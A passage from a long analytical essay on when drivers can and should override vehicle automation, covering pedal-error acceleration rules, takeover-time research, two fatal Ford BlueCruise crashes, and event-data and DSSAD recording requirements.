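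UN Regulation 175, which countries adopted in November 2024 after Japan proposed it, sets a standard for systems that limit acceleration when a driver presses the accelerator by mistake. A summary by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* (2026), describes the test. With the car stationary 1.0 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle, the tester presses the accelerator to the floor. The car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% slower than it would have been going without the obstacle.

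The original rule covered vehicles and walls as obstacles. A revision adds pedestrians and also covers cars that are already creeping forward because the driver has released the brake. A creeping car passes if it avoids the collision or if the device restrains its acceleration by the moment of impact. In Japan, the stricter version will apply to new models from September 2030 and to existing models from September 2032, according to MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置の基準を強化します！* (2026). About 90% of new cars there already had some such device by 2022, as Asia Business Daily's *"Please Take Your Foot Off the Accelerator" Warning* reports.

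Not all governments welcomed the idea at first. According to the UN record of Japan's *Proposal to start discussions on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (ACPE)* (2022), the French representative asked about false positives, and the German representative said these systems needed regulation because they could override the driver. The carmakers' international association pointed out that regulators had so far rejected overriding the driver in simpler systems such as automatic emergency braking.

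The UNECE rules for automatic emergency braking in cars and vans let the driver override the system at any time by a conscious action, such as steering or "an accelerator kick-down" (pressing the pedal right down). These rules treat the kick-down as a decision to respect, while another UN regulation treats much the same foot movement as a probable mistake.

A reasonable explanation is that drivers in moving traffic sometimes have to accelerate out of danger, while drivers a metre from a wall almost never do. But a driver who confuses the pedals at 30 mph can cancel the braking that would have saved her. The pedal-error test doesn't cover her situation or high-speed crashes like the one in Katy. *Driver's Pedal Control for Detecting Pedal Misapplication* (2025) examines how drivers use the accelerator, with the aim of detecting errors at various speeds.

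The guardian angel experiment suggests that lighter pressure on the accelerator is an even poorer sign of what a driver wants. Most drivers kept pressing the pedal throughout the manoeuvre that avoided the police car, and nearly all of them approved of the manoeuvre afterwards. If any pressure on the pedal had cancelled the braking, many of those rescues might have failed.

Speed assistance is gentler still, because drivers can press through it or switch it off. New cars in the European Union must have a system that alerts drivers when they exceed the limit or pushes back against the accelerator. A hard cap would be more effective against reckless drivers, and the strength of the objection to it depends largely on where the cap is set. A 30 mph cap in a 30 mph zone would prevent someone from speeding up to escape a drifting lorry, and a misread sign could hold a car to 30 mph on a motorway.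 If the cap in that zone were 60 mph, it would rarely stop anyone with a good reason to go faster, so R would be small, although a misread sign would still cause problems.

### Whether one override should always work

The best reason for an override that nothing can block is that the fault that makes it necessary may also cause the car to resist it. For example, if the car brakes for a shadow and the driver accelerates in response, the software classifies this as accelerating into an obstacle. The car's estimate of p is therefore highest when she is right to override it.

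This could happen under the current rules for Level 3. The introduction to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) says that the driver can always override the system, but a later UNECE text allows the system to reduce or suppress an input that it detects is creating an imminent risk of collision. A second, independent sensor would help only if it didn't misread the same shadow.

Accountability is another reason, since it would be unfair to hold a Level 2 driver responsible for a car that could refuse her braking input. Trust matters too, because a driver who has once felt the car resist her input for no reason may switch the system off permanently, as most of the guardian angel participants expected to do.

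However, an override that always works also works for a driver who is drunk or has collapsed with a foot on the accelerator. Pedal error is especially difficult to handle because a driver who has hit the wrong pedal usually thinks she is braking, so she presses harder when the car speeds up. If pressing harder overrides the device, it will fail to stop the drivers it was meant to stop.

But nearly all these examples involve the accelerator, so they do little to justify resisting the brake. Needless gentle braking seldom hurts anyone, so a car that is already moving should always slow down when an alert driver brakes. NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, once proposed a similar rule that would have required the brake to be able to override the accelerator, largely because floor mats had trapped accelerator pedals.

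Designers can reasonably make it harder to override the system with the accelerator, as long as drivers can still do so through an action that a confused person wouldn't perform by accident. For example, the device could require the driver to press the brake after it cuts in, and then the accelerator again. Someone who can find the brake on purpose is probably no longer confusing the pedals. The driver on the level crossing would lose a second or two, provided she knew the sequence.

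Steering overrides are harder to decide on, because a swerve can kill someone if it is unnecessary but must happen immediately if it is needed. The vehicle can easily filter out an accidental nudge of the wheel, but it should normally obey a firm turn by a driver who is watching the road. The automatic swerve reported in some Teslas roughly follows this pattern.

A driver's deliberate decision to drive at people in order to hurt them deserves refusal. A device that restrains the car when a pedestrian is in front of it would hinder such an attack without having to detect a motive. It would also hinder a driver trying to escape from a carjacker standing in front of the car. The law might excuse her for driving at him, but a sensor that measures distance can't distinguish her escape from an attack.

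### What a passenger in a driverless car should be able to do

A passenger in a Level 4 car may have called it because she was drunk or wanted to sleep, so there is little reason to let her steer. But she may know about things the car's sensors can't detect, such as chest pain or a threat from another passenger, so she needs a way to end the journey.

Waymo riders can press a button, in the app or on a screen in the car, to have the car pull over at a suitable place. They can also call a support agent. The company asks them not to touch the steering wheel or pedals. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has built a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. In both cases the passenger can have the car stop, but the system chooses where.

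That division is sensible for most requests. On many modern trains, the emergency handle similarly alerts the driver, who can continue to the next station so that passengers aren't stranded in a tunnel. Delaying the stop becomes hard to defend if the car is heading into floodwater or the cabin is filling with smoke. On a city street at 20 mph, an immediate stop in the lane will usually do little more than delay other people, so the passenger should be able to insist on one. On a motorway, the same stop could kill the passenger and the people behind, so the car should at least try to reach the hard shoulder first.

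Stopping doesn't help a passenger if the danger is outside the car. Someone can trap a driverless car by standing in front of it, and the passenger may badly want it to move. She shouldn't be able to make it drive into a person, but a support agent who can see the street through the cameras could keep the doors locked, call the police, and have the car reverse or take another route.

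## Whether people can take over in time

Whether a driver can realistically intervene depends mostly on how much time she has, and much of it passes before she touches a pedal.

Suppose a Level 3 user is reading a message on a motorway when the car issues a takeover request. She has to notice the sound, look up at the road, and get her hands to the wheel and a foot to the brake. She also has to understand the scene, perhaps a closed lane ahead and a van approaching from behind, choose between braking and changing lanes, carry out that choice, and stabilise the car. These stages overlap, since she can reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong.

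A Level 2 driver often gets no audible warning and has to notice by watching the road that the car is about to do the wrong thing. Even seeing a hazard may not be enough to make the driver take over. The NTSB cites research on drivers who saw one ahead but expected the car to respond to it.

### Takeover time, time budget and quality

Takeover time is how long the driver takes to respond to a request. The time budget is how long she has between the request and the point where the system reaches its limits. Takeover quality is how well she drives once she has control. A driver who wrenches the wheel after one second and ends up in the next lane has a short takeover time but poor takeover quality. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026), which is about scents as an early warning, cites several experiments in which quick responses went with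 poorer control of steering or speed.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles published since 2010. It defines takeover time as ending at the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way. Its takeover times therefore leave out the last stage, stabilizing the car.

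Takeover times vary widely. An earlier analysis of 520 takeovers, which Liang and colleagues cite, found study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, the mean was 1.14 seconds, though the drivers were presumably testers who expected trouble.

The review identifies 23 influences on takeover time. Some make the task harder, such as dense traffic, and others affect the driver's ability to do it, such as drowsiness. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic density. Older drivers were slower in one study but not in another. Drivers take about the same time to get their hands and feet into position in different situations, so most of the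 variation probably comes from how long they take to understand the scene and decide what to do.

Drivers also respond faster when they have less time. Those given 5 seconds to take over responded in 2.10 seconds on average, while those given 7 seconds took 2.89. A fast response is therefore poor evidence that the warning came early enough, because it may only show that the driver had no time to look around.

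Researchers have often tested a time budget of 7 seconds, but some found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation. Recommended budgets run from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times from the recommended budgets and found an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Even this buffer may be too short. In eight of the eleven studies they tabulate, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so a longer one might have worked better.

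Takeover times also vary widely between drivers. When there was no emergency, drivers in one study took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, so a car that allows only for the average driver will leave some ordinary people without enough time. Liang and colleagues therefore favour an adaptive budget, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need in this situation and adds a buffer. They suspect that very long budgets also do some harm, because a driver who sees no reason for the request may take it for a false alarm, but this is a hypothesis they have not fitted to data. Older participants in one study preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15.

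### What simulators leave out

Most of this research took place in driving simulators, where nobody can get hurt and the experimenter decides when to issue the takeover request. This makes it easy to compare warnings, but the results are much less informative about Level 2 drivers, who often get no request.

Participants in an experiment also tend to expect a hazard. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which half of the video clips contained a hazard, and people reliably detected it from less than half a second of footage. In another study, only 1% of the clips contained one, and people missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. A driver on a quiet motorway is much more like the second group, and may have learned from months of uneventful journeys not to expect a hazard.

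Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from ordinary journeys by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each recording covers the 10 seconds before and the 10 seconds after the system disengaged, and combines video of the road with data on the pedals, steering and speed. Carmakers' own systems were driving in about two-thirds of the recordings, and openpilot, an open-source driver assistance program, was driving in the rest. People keen enough to run openpilot are probably not typical drivers.

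Most of the takeovers look routine. About 60% happened close to a turn, a lane change, or a stop at a red light or stop sign, which many Level 2 systems cannot handle. The recordings show what was happening on the road but not what the driver was thinking. Wang and Zhou excluded these takeovers and studied 6,206 others in which the car was keeping its lane or following traffic.

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 takeovers with signs of danger, such as very hard braking. In 43% of these, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead, and in 11% another vehicle had suddenly cut in. In nearly a third of the rapid approaches, a vehicle clearly visible on the video was missing from the car's recorded signals, or appeared late or inconsistently. Some of these drivers may have taken over because the system had not detected a vehicle they could see, but Wang and Zhou could not trace the mismatch to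 a particular fault.

Wang and Zhou's analysis gives a better idea of what prompts a takeover. They modelled how people brake after taking over, then compared that with what the car had been doing just beforehand. The more the car was closing in compared with the model, the more likely the driver was to take over soon afterwards. But this comparison predicted takeovers only slightly better than simpler measures such as closing speed, so it falls well short of explaining why drivers intervene.

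### What happens after the driver steps in

Drivers usually braked in a short burst that peaked just after the system disengaged. They steered for several seconds, and more of them pressed the accelerator later, perhaps to get back up to speed. In the rapid approaches, half the drivers braked harder than about 3.3 m/s² at their peak, and 17% braked harder than 5 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

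Taking over did not end the danger at once. Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a car closing a 50-metre gap at 10 metres per second has 5 seconds. Among 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing in when the system disengaged, 78.5% reached a lower time to collision in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When the driver braked, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

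It would be a mistake to conclude that these drivers braked too little. Let s be the gap, c the closing speed, and b the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed. Time to collision is s/c, and it changes at the rate

−1 + s × b / c²

so it starts to rise only when b is greater than c²/s. In the example, that means 2 m/s². But if the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, avoiding it takes only c²/(2s), or 1 m/s². A driver who brakes steadily at 1.5 m/s² will stop closing in before reaching the other car, even though the time to collision falls at first.

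Wang and Zhou's data can't show how many of these takeovers were necessary, because nobody knows what would have happened if the system had stayed on. The data also show little about drivers who should have taken over but didn't.

### Wrong beliefs about what the car is doing

A driver may have plenty of time and still fail to take over because she thinks the car is steering when it isn't. Van der Ploeg and colleagues call this mode confusion, which they define as a mismatch between the user's mental model of a system and reality. They say it can happen because the driver misreads what the system is doing, misunderstands what it can do, or fails to see why its limits are dangerous.

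Their road tests with the Level 3 BMW produced an example of each. The car also has two Level 2 modes, one that requires hands on the wheel and one that doesn't. The researchers had read in the handbook that the car offers the hands-free mode automatically, so they expected it to switch over by itself. Instead, the dashboard showed only that the mode was ready, and the car switched when the driver let go of the wheel. Since people who had studied the handbook got this wrong, an owner who has only skimmed it certainly could too.

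The driver who floored the accelerator without gripping the wheel had misread the situation differently. His car was well placed in its lane and the traffic ahead was pulling away, so speeding up seemed the obvious way to take control. When nothing happened, he thought he had become a hazard to the cars around him. Other drivers in the tests managed the same handover easily when they had no urgent need to speed up or brake, because they naturally took hold of the wheel first.

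The third example is the message, given without a countdown before the roadworks, that Personal Pilot would end soon. Van der Ploeg and colleagues thought a driver might take "soon" to mean 10 to 30 seconds, but a Level 3 car may allow only five to ten seconds, or less, after the takeover request. A driver who expected the longer time could sensibly finish typing a message first.

These incidents come from a pilot test of one car, so they don't show how often drivers get confused. Earlier road studies suggest that confusion is common, at least in the Teslas they used. In one study, participants believed the car was steering when only cruise control was on, or when they were driving manually. They often discovered their mistake only when the researchers told them or the car did something unexpected. One man realised when he had to steer. None of the confusion in these studies led to a dangerous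 situation. Confusion can be hard to tell apart from distraction, which slows drivers' responses in the same way.

Mode confusion bears on the duty to intervene because a driver can act only on what she believes. If she reasonably thinks the car is in control, perhaps because the display is ambiguous, it is unfair to blame her for the seconds she loses finding out that it isn't. Her mistake is much harder to excuse if she never learned what the symbols mean.

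### San Antonio: a second of attention in five

The two fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024 show that a driver can have enough time to intervene and still fail to do so. In San Antonio, the road was straight, dry and lit, and the driver had a clear view of the stationary Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The driver of a Chevrolet that had just avoided the Honda said she hadn't needed to jerk the wheel.

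The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The car had warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before. Each warning meant that he had been looking away for at least 5 seconds. In the last 5 seconds his eyes moved like this:

| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
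| Screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The driver looked at the road for one of the five seconds, in glances too short for him to recognise that the Honda wasn't moving. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told the police. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

The driver monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout those 5 seconds. It warned drivers only after they had looked away for 5 continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road normally restarted the timer. In principle, a driver could look at the road for about 4% of the time and never receive a warning. His three looks at the screen were each shorter than the 2-second maximum in American guidelines for in-car devices, so judging each glance separately gave little basis for a warning.

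His glances away from the road were much more worrying taken together, as the NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, expects monitoring systems to detect repeated glances away from the road that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. A system built to that standard might have warned him again, although he may have reset the count by looking up for 2 seconds before the final five seconds.

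It is uncertain whether another warning would have saved the Honda's driver, since the first two had so little effect. The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction caused by relying too much on the automation. It said the system's inability to detect the Honda also contributed, as did the Honda's position in the lane, where its driver had stopped, possibly because he was very drunk.

### Philadelphia: eyes forward, but probably on a phone

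In the Philadelphia crash, the monitoring system recorded the driver's eyes on the windscreen throughout the last 5 seconds before impact and classed her as attentive with high confidence. But a photograph from the system's camera, taken 2 seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

Investigators put another driver in the same model of car, in the same position, and asked him to look at a phone held there. Every time, the system recorded him as looking at the windscreen. It monitored his face from below, on the steering column, so it could not detect anything between the wheel and the windscreen that blocked his view. Phone records show that the driver in the crash was not calling or texting, but the NTSB could not examine her phone to find out whether she was using an app.

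She had also been drinking. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired, and cannabis may have made her impairment worse. Ford had not designed the monitoring system to detect impairment. She told police she was doing no more than 64 mph, but the car was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone.

The clear view along the curve was at least 524 feet, which gave her about 5 seconds at her actual speed instead of the nearly 8 she would have had at the speed limit. A driver also needs some of that distance to brake, so the last column below gives the longest a driver could have waited before braking and still stopped in time, assuming hard braking at 7 m/s² on a dry road.

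| Crash | Speed | Clear view | Braking distance | Time to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | 74.7 mph | 1,300 ft | 261 ft | 9.5 s |
| Philadelphia, actual speed | 71 mph | 524 ft | 236 ft | 2.8 s |
| Philadelphia, at the limit | 45 mph | 524 ft | 95 ft | 6.5 s |

At 71 mph, a driver who took 2.72 seconds to respond, the overall mean Liang and colleagues report, would have stopped with only a few feet to spare. At 45 mph, she would have had more than twice that long to respond. The driver in Philadelphia may have had less time, because the car that swerved around the stationary vehicles could have hidden them for part of her approach. Ford's recording of the vehicles ahead covered only the last 2 seconds, so the NTSB could not tell how long they were hidden. It still concluded that she had an adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and at least begin to avoid it.

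### What a supervising driver owes

Both drivers had agreed to supervise the system, and one can argue that this makes them responsible for failing to intervene. Ford's handbook stated that they were responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles and understood how the system worked. Neither driver could have prevented the crash in the final half-second, but that doesn't excuse them, just as it doesn't excuse someone who falls asleep at the wheel after ignoring an hour of yawning. The duty to intervene includes a duty to stay able to intervene. Anyone who can't keep watching can switch the system off, and a person who has been drinking shouldn't be driving at all.

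The opposing argument is that the design required drivers to do something people are bad at. The NTSB says that decades of research in several industries show that people monitor automation poorly, and every Level 2 crash it had previously investigated also involved a driver who relied on the system too much. Drivers use their phones and screens more when Level 2 is on, and many owners believe this is safer than doing so while driving manually. In an earlier Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, the system was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. If nearly all drivers fail at monitoring in the same way, telling them to try harder is unlikely to help much.

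These drivers also had less protection from Ford's design than they might have assumed. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for vehicles it has only ever detected as stationary, because braking for a misidentified sign or bridge could cause a rear-end crash. Both cars were going faster than that. The handbook did not mention this limit, and Ford told investigators that it would not expect automatic emergency braking of that generation to respond in such conditions either. In practice, the driver was the only safeguard against a stopped car at night, on motorways where Ford had approved hands-free driving.

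The first argument is stronger in Philadelphia. Drinking, speeding and holding up a phone were all choices, and no reasonable monitoring system would make them acceptable. In San Antonio the design deserves more criticism, because glancing at directions is ordinary and a fifth of a second of attention was enough to restart the timer. But the driver had received two warnings in half a minute and went back to the screen after each. The NTSB blamed his distraction and recommended that Ford change the monitoring in new cars so that it detects accumulated short glances and distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it. Better monitoring would make lapses rarer, but drivers would still have a duty to watch the road.

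A fair duty to supervise covers what drivers can control, such as staying sober, putting the phone away, keeping to a speed that leaves time to react, and turning the system off when they notice they have stopped watching. It can't include an hour of perfect vigilance, which hardly anyone could manage. Nearly everyone's mind sometimes wanders for two seconds on an empty road, so a manufacturer that relies on the driver's attention has to plan for such lapses.

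At Level 3 the manufacturer carries more of this burden because it has told the user she may look away. Liang and colleagues describe a time budget as an assumption about what the driver can do. If the car allows 5 seconds and an alert, sober user needs 7 to understand a complicated scene, the manufacturer has set her a task she could not do in the time, and she hasn't neglected her duty.

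## What vehicles record about who was in control

People are unreliable witnesses to the last seconds before a crash. The driver in San Antonio did not recall any warnings, though his Ford had issued two in the last half-minute. The driver in Philadelphia underestimated her speed. Investigators therefore rely heavily on data stored by the vehicle to determine whether someone overrode the system or should have.

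A vehicle's records can hold three separate facts: whether the system was active, whether it signaled the person to take over, and what the person did. Suppose a file shows a Level 2 system going from active to stand-by four seconds before impact. The driver may have caused the change by braking, with or without a warning, or the system may have reached its limits and disengaged by itself. A file that shows only a pressed brake pedal doesn't establish whether the system was active before the driver braked. She may have been driving without automation for the past hour.

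### Event data recorders

An event data recorder (EDR) is usually part of the module that controls the airbags. It continuously overwrites a short buffer of readings and saves them only when an impact is hard enough to cross a threshold or an airbag fires. An override that prevents a crash normally leaves no EDR record, so a collection of EDR files will contain many interventions that failed and hardly any that worked.

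The American rule for event data recorders (EDRs), 49 CFR Part 563, originally required 5 seconds of data before the crash, at 2 readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds at 10 readings a second. Manufacturers were to comply from September 2027, but after they objected, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delayed the requirement. It now applies to 25% of a manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles built in the year from 1 September 2028, 50% and 75% in the next two years, and all of them from 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032. A car built in late 2026 can therefore lawfully save only 5 seconds of data.

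The faster rate matters because many overrides are brief. If a driver taps the brake for 0.3 seconds, a recorder that takes a reading every 0.5 seconds has a 40% chance of missing the tap. A recorder that takes a reading every 0.1 seconds captures it about three times. The faster rate also lets investigators locate the start of braking much more precisely, because a car at 72 mph travels 53 feet between readings at the old rate and under 11 feet at the new one.

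The longer period matters when the override began early. If a driver floors the accelerator 12 seconds before a crash and holds it down, a 5-second record shows the pedal down throughout but not when the driver pressed it. NHTSA was concerned mainly with junctions. Its research found that 5 seconds captured less than 1% of the total time of events at junctions, while 20 seconds would capture up to 95% of the stages of crossing one, including a rolling stop or running a red light.

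Neither version requires an EDR to record whether an automated system was driving. The EDRs in the two Fords stored some data on automatic emergency braking, which the rule doesn't require either. This data was useful because it showed that the drivers hadn't switched the feature off. It also showed that neither car requested braking. But the EDRs stored nothing about BlueCruise.

The rule also applies only to cars that have an EDR, and no American rule requires one, although the NTSB cites an estimate that 99.5% of passenger vehicles from the 2021 model year can record such data. In the argument over the delay, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, said that the change needed only minor software work and a little more memory. Suppliers replied that a longer recording takes longer to save, so the device may need larger capacitors to keep it running if the crash cuts the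 power. NHTSA estimated the cost at between $0.87 and $2.20 per vehicle, which is hardly a heavy burden. Its better argument for the delay was that manufacturers who could not redesign their EDRs in time might switch them off, which they could legally do because EDRs are voluntary.

### Five records of one crash

To learn what BlueCruise was doing, investigators had to use equipment that Ford had installed for its own purposes. Two modules in the car stored data around a crash, one for driver monitoring and one for BlueCruise itself. Two telematics programs, which the NTSB calls Telematic One and Telematic Two, sent data to Ford over mobile networks or Wi-Fi. Together with the EDR, that makes five possible records of the Philadelphia crash:

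| Record | Period covered before impact | Was the system active? | Did it warn the driver? | What did the driver do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDR | 5 seconds | Not recorded | Not recorded | No braking, acceleration or evasive steering |
| Driver monitoring module | 5 seconds | Cruise control active | Driver classed as attentive | Eyes towards the windscreen |
| BlueCruise module | 2 seconds | Hands-free mode on | No warning | No override |
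| Telematic One | None of the journey | – | – | – |
| Telematic Two | From 16 minutes to 23 seconds | Changes of mode | One warning, at 26 seconds | Eyes on or off the road |

The BlueCruise module came closest to answering all three questions, but for only 2 seconds. Until the moment of impact, it recorded no driver override of either emergency braking or cruise control. In the next reading, 0.2 seconds after impact, both had changed to "Override". The car had just hit a stationary vehicle at 72 mph, so the crash most likely threw the driver against the controls or disturbed the sensors. If the module had taken only one reading a second, or its clock had been slightly wrong, an investigator might have thought she pressed the accelerator just before the crash.

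The same module recorded that the car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but not whether the warning sounded. This gap would matter much more in a dispute over a takeover request, where the manufacturer could show that the software issued the request and the driver could truthfully say she never heard it.

The BlueCruise module recorded nothing about the San Antonio crash, so investigators had no forward camera images and no record of whether the sensors had detected the Honda. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power had stopped the module from saving the data. The NTSB noted that the car's hazard lights were flashing when police arrived, so the car still had power, though that does not rule out a brief interruption or a broken connection to the module. The investigation never found the cause.

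The driver monitoring module survived both crashes. It saves data only while BlueCruise is engaged, and only after a trigger such as an airbag deployment or sudden braking, so a recording is evidence that the system was on. But an override might leave no recording if the driver cancels BlueCruise gently and crashes three seconds later, because the system would no longer be engaged when the airbags deployed.

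Telematic One took a reading every second on the roads where Ford allows hands-free driving. For about 10 minutes of the San Antonio journey, it recorded the car switching between manual driving, adaptive cruise control and BlueCruise. Twice, as BlueCruise changed from hands-free to hands-on mode, the car prompted the driver to hold the wheel and detected his hands turning it within 2 seconds. Investigators can use such a record to establish the order of mode changes, prompts and responses, but these data end five and a half minutes before the crash.

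Telematic Two tracked the driver's gaze and recorded data when something changed. In Philadelphia, less than two minutes before the crash, it recorded BlueCruise going from stand-by to off, back to stand-by, into hands-on mode and then into hands-free mode within 27 seconds. But, as the NTSB notes, the data do not show whether the driver or the system made each change, which an investigator needs to know to determine whether someone overrode the system.

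### What cameras add

Unlike pedal and steering data, camera footage can show what was on the road, and so whether an override was reasonable. But cameras produce far more data than a vehicle can easily store. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alhabib and Yadav, 2024), a review of how such vehicles handle data, puts the output of a car's cameras at 20 to 40 megabytes a second, or 72 to 144 gigabytes an hour. Manufacturers therefore have to choose what to save, and Ford chose to save very little.

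The forward camera in the Philadelphia car saved six low-resolution images, one a second, each 120 by 160 pixels. The car travelled about 105 feet between images. The image from one second before impact still showed the stationary car about 100 feet ahead and what appeared to be a person standing beside it. The NTSB could see that the stationary car's central brake light was off, but it could not tell whether the lights at the sides were on or reflecting the Ford's headlights.

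The driver-facing camera saved a single photograph, taken 2 seconds before impact. In Philadelphia, it showed the object in the driver's hand. In San Antonio, gaze data from the camera module show the driver looking back and forth between the screen and the road, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. The photograph alone could suggest that he was falling asleep, because it shows him sitting upright with his head on or close to the headrest, one eye apparently closed and the other partly open.

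If a driver means to brake but presses the accelerator, the event data recorder (EDR) will store the accelerator position accurately, and the record will look the same as if she had meant to speed up. A camera in the footwell would show whether her foot had slipped or gone straight to the wrong pedal, but not what she intended.

### Recorders designed to show who was driving

A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) is meant to record what event data recorders (EDRs) leave out. According to NHTSA, an EDR stores a series of measurements for reconstructing a crash, while a DSSAD stores time-stamped "flags" that distinguish human from machine operation. For example, it might show a takeover request at 14:02:10, a deactivation at 14:02:14 and a collision at 14:02:16. An investigator would then know that the person had 4 seconds between the request and the change of control, and that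 the system was off for the last 2 seconds before the collision.

*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, describes two main uses for vehicle records. Records of handovers help determine who was responsible for driving at the time, and records of the car's emergency procedures show whether it followed the right ones, such as stopping safely when nobody takes over.

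UN Regulation 157, the Level 3 rule, requires the recorder to store the reason the system was deactivated, because a record of deactivation alone would leave the same uncertainty as Ford's telematics. It distinguishes between a driver who switches the system off, one who overrides it by steering, and one who overrides it with the brake or accelerator while holding the wheel. It also requires a flag when the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input, so investigators can check a driver's claim that the car resisted her.

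The UN forum for vehicle rules has since adopted a broader regulation on automated driving systems, in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle regulation. It is now UN Regulation 185, and it covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* describes two kinds of data that the recorder must store. The first is time-stamped events, including activation, deactivation, departures from the operational design domain and the system's fallback response. The second is a continuous series of readings of the vehicle's motion and sensor information around a trigger such as a collision.

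The drafters added images to the second kind late in the process. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a correction to the draft dated 16 April, makes them mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. The drafters changed the recording specifications further before the vote, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Seven seconds of images would be much better than the 2 seconds from Philadelphia. At 71 mph a car covers about 730 feet in 7 seconds, and the driver there had 524 feet of clear road. The images would therefore probably have shown whether the swerving car ahead had hidden the stationary ones.

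However, these rules require a DSSAD only for automated driving systems at Level 3 or above. BlueCruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are Level 2, so cars with these systems don't need one, even though their drivers override the system every day. The recorders that can best identify an override are therefore compulsory mainly in cars that few people own.

### How Europe, Germany and China compare

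European Union law partly covers Level 2. New models have needed an EDR since July 2022, and all new passenger cars since July 2024. The recorder must store the state of the car's safety and accident-avoidance systems. The NTSB notes that the requirement does not mention partial automation, but believes that it covers partial automation in effect, because adaptive cruise control and automatic lane steering are among those systems.

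The UN rule on event data recorders (EDRs), as published by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, does not require a car to record data that none of its sensors or systems provide in the specified format. In April 2026, a UNECE working group proposed adding provisions for driver assistance systems, with more kinds of data and faster readings, which suggests that its experts did not think the existing rule covered these systems well enough.

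Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required cars with a Level 3 or higher system to store the time and the car's position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system issues a takeover request, or the system develops a fault. These entries would settle whether the system was active and whether it had issued a takeover request. They would show much less about what the driver did next, so an investigator would still need the event data recorder (EDR).

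China's mandatory standard for these recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect at the start of 2026. It also applies from Level 3 upwards, but it sets technical requirements for the device itself, including data security and the ability to survive a crash. China's representative said the country's wider rules for automated driving follow the UN draft with additional detail, according to a meeting record in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

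The United States had no DSSAD requirement in late 2026. A group from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) asked NHTSA to adopt the institute's DSSAD standard as part of the EDR rule. The agency declined because the standard was outside the scope of its proposal, and said it would continue to treat the two recorders separately. A requirement could still come through the UN. Alongside Regulation 185, the UN adopted a companion text that GlobalAutoRegs lists as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. A country that votes for such a text must begin considering whether to adopt it into domestic law.

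### Nine years of recommendations

The NTSB first asked for better records in 2017, after investigating the fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida. It made three recommendations:

- The Department of Transportation should define the data needed to understand an automated control system's part in a crash, including its control status and how often and for how long it acted.
- NHTSA should use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles and make sure that investigators could readily obtain the data.
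- NHTSA should define a standard reporting format and require manufacturers to report crashes and the miles people drove with the systems on.

By 2020 the NTSB had classed the response to all three recommendations as unacceptable. In 2024 NHTSA listed a plan to consider adding partial automation to the EDR rule, but it dropped the plan in 2025. In March 2026 the NTSB closed the recommendations, again classing the response as unacceptable, and replaced them with a more specific one. The NTSB now wants EDRs in all new cars capable of Level 2 to record whether the system was available, whether it was engaged or had blocked activation, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults.

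This would answer the first two questions about an override, and the pedal data that EDRs already store would help with the third. But the list is only a minimum, and it does not include the reason for a disengagement. Even with a record that met it, investigators might have to infer from the pedals and steering whether the driver ended the system's control. That inference might be unreliable when the driver's inputs and the system's status changed within the same tenth of a second. Regulators could easily fix this by copying the reason codes from UN Regulation 157.

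### The American crash-reporting order

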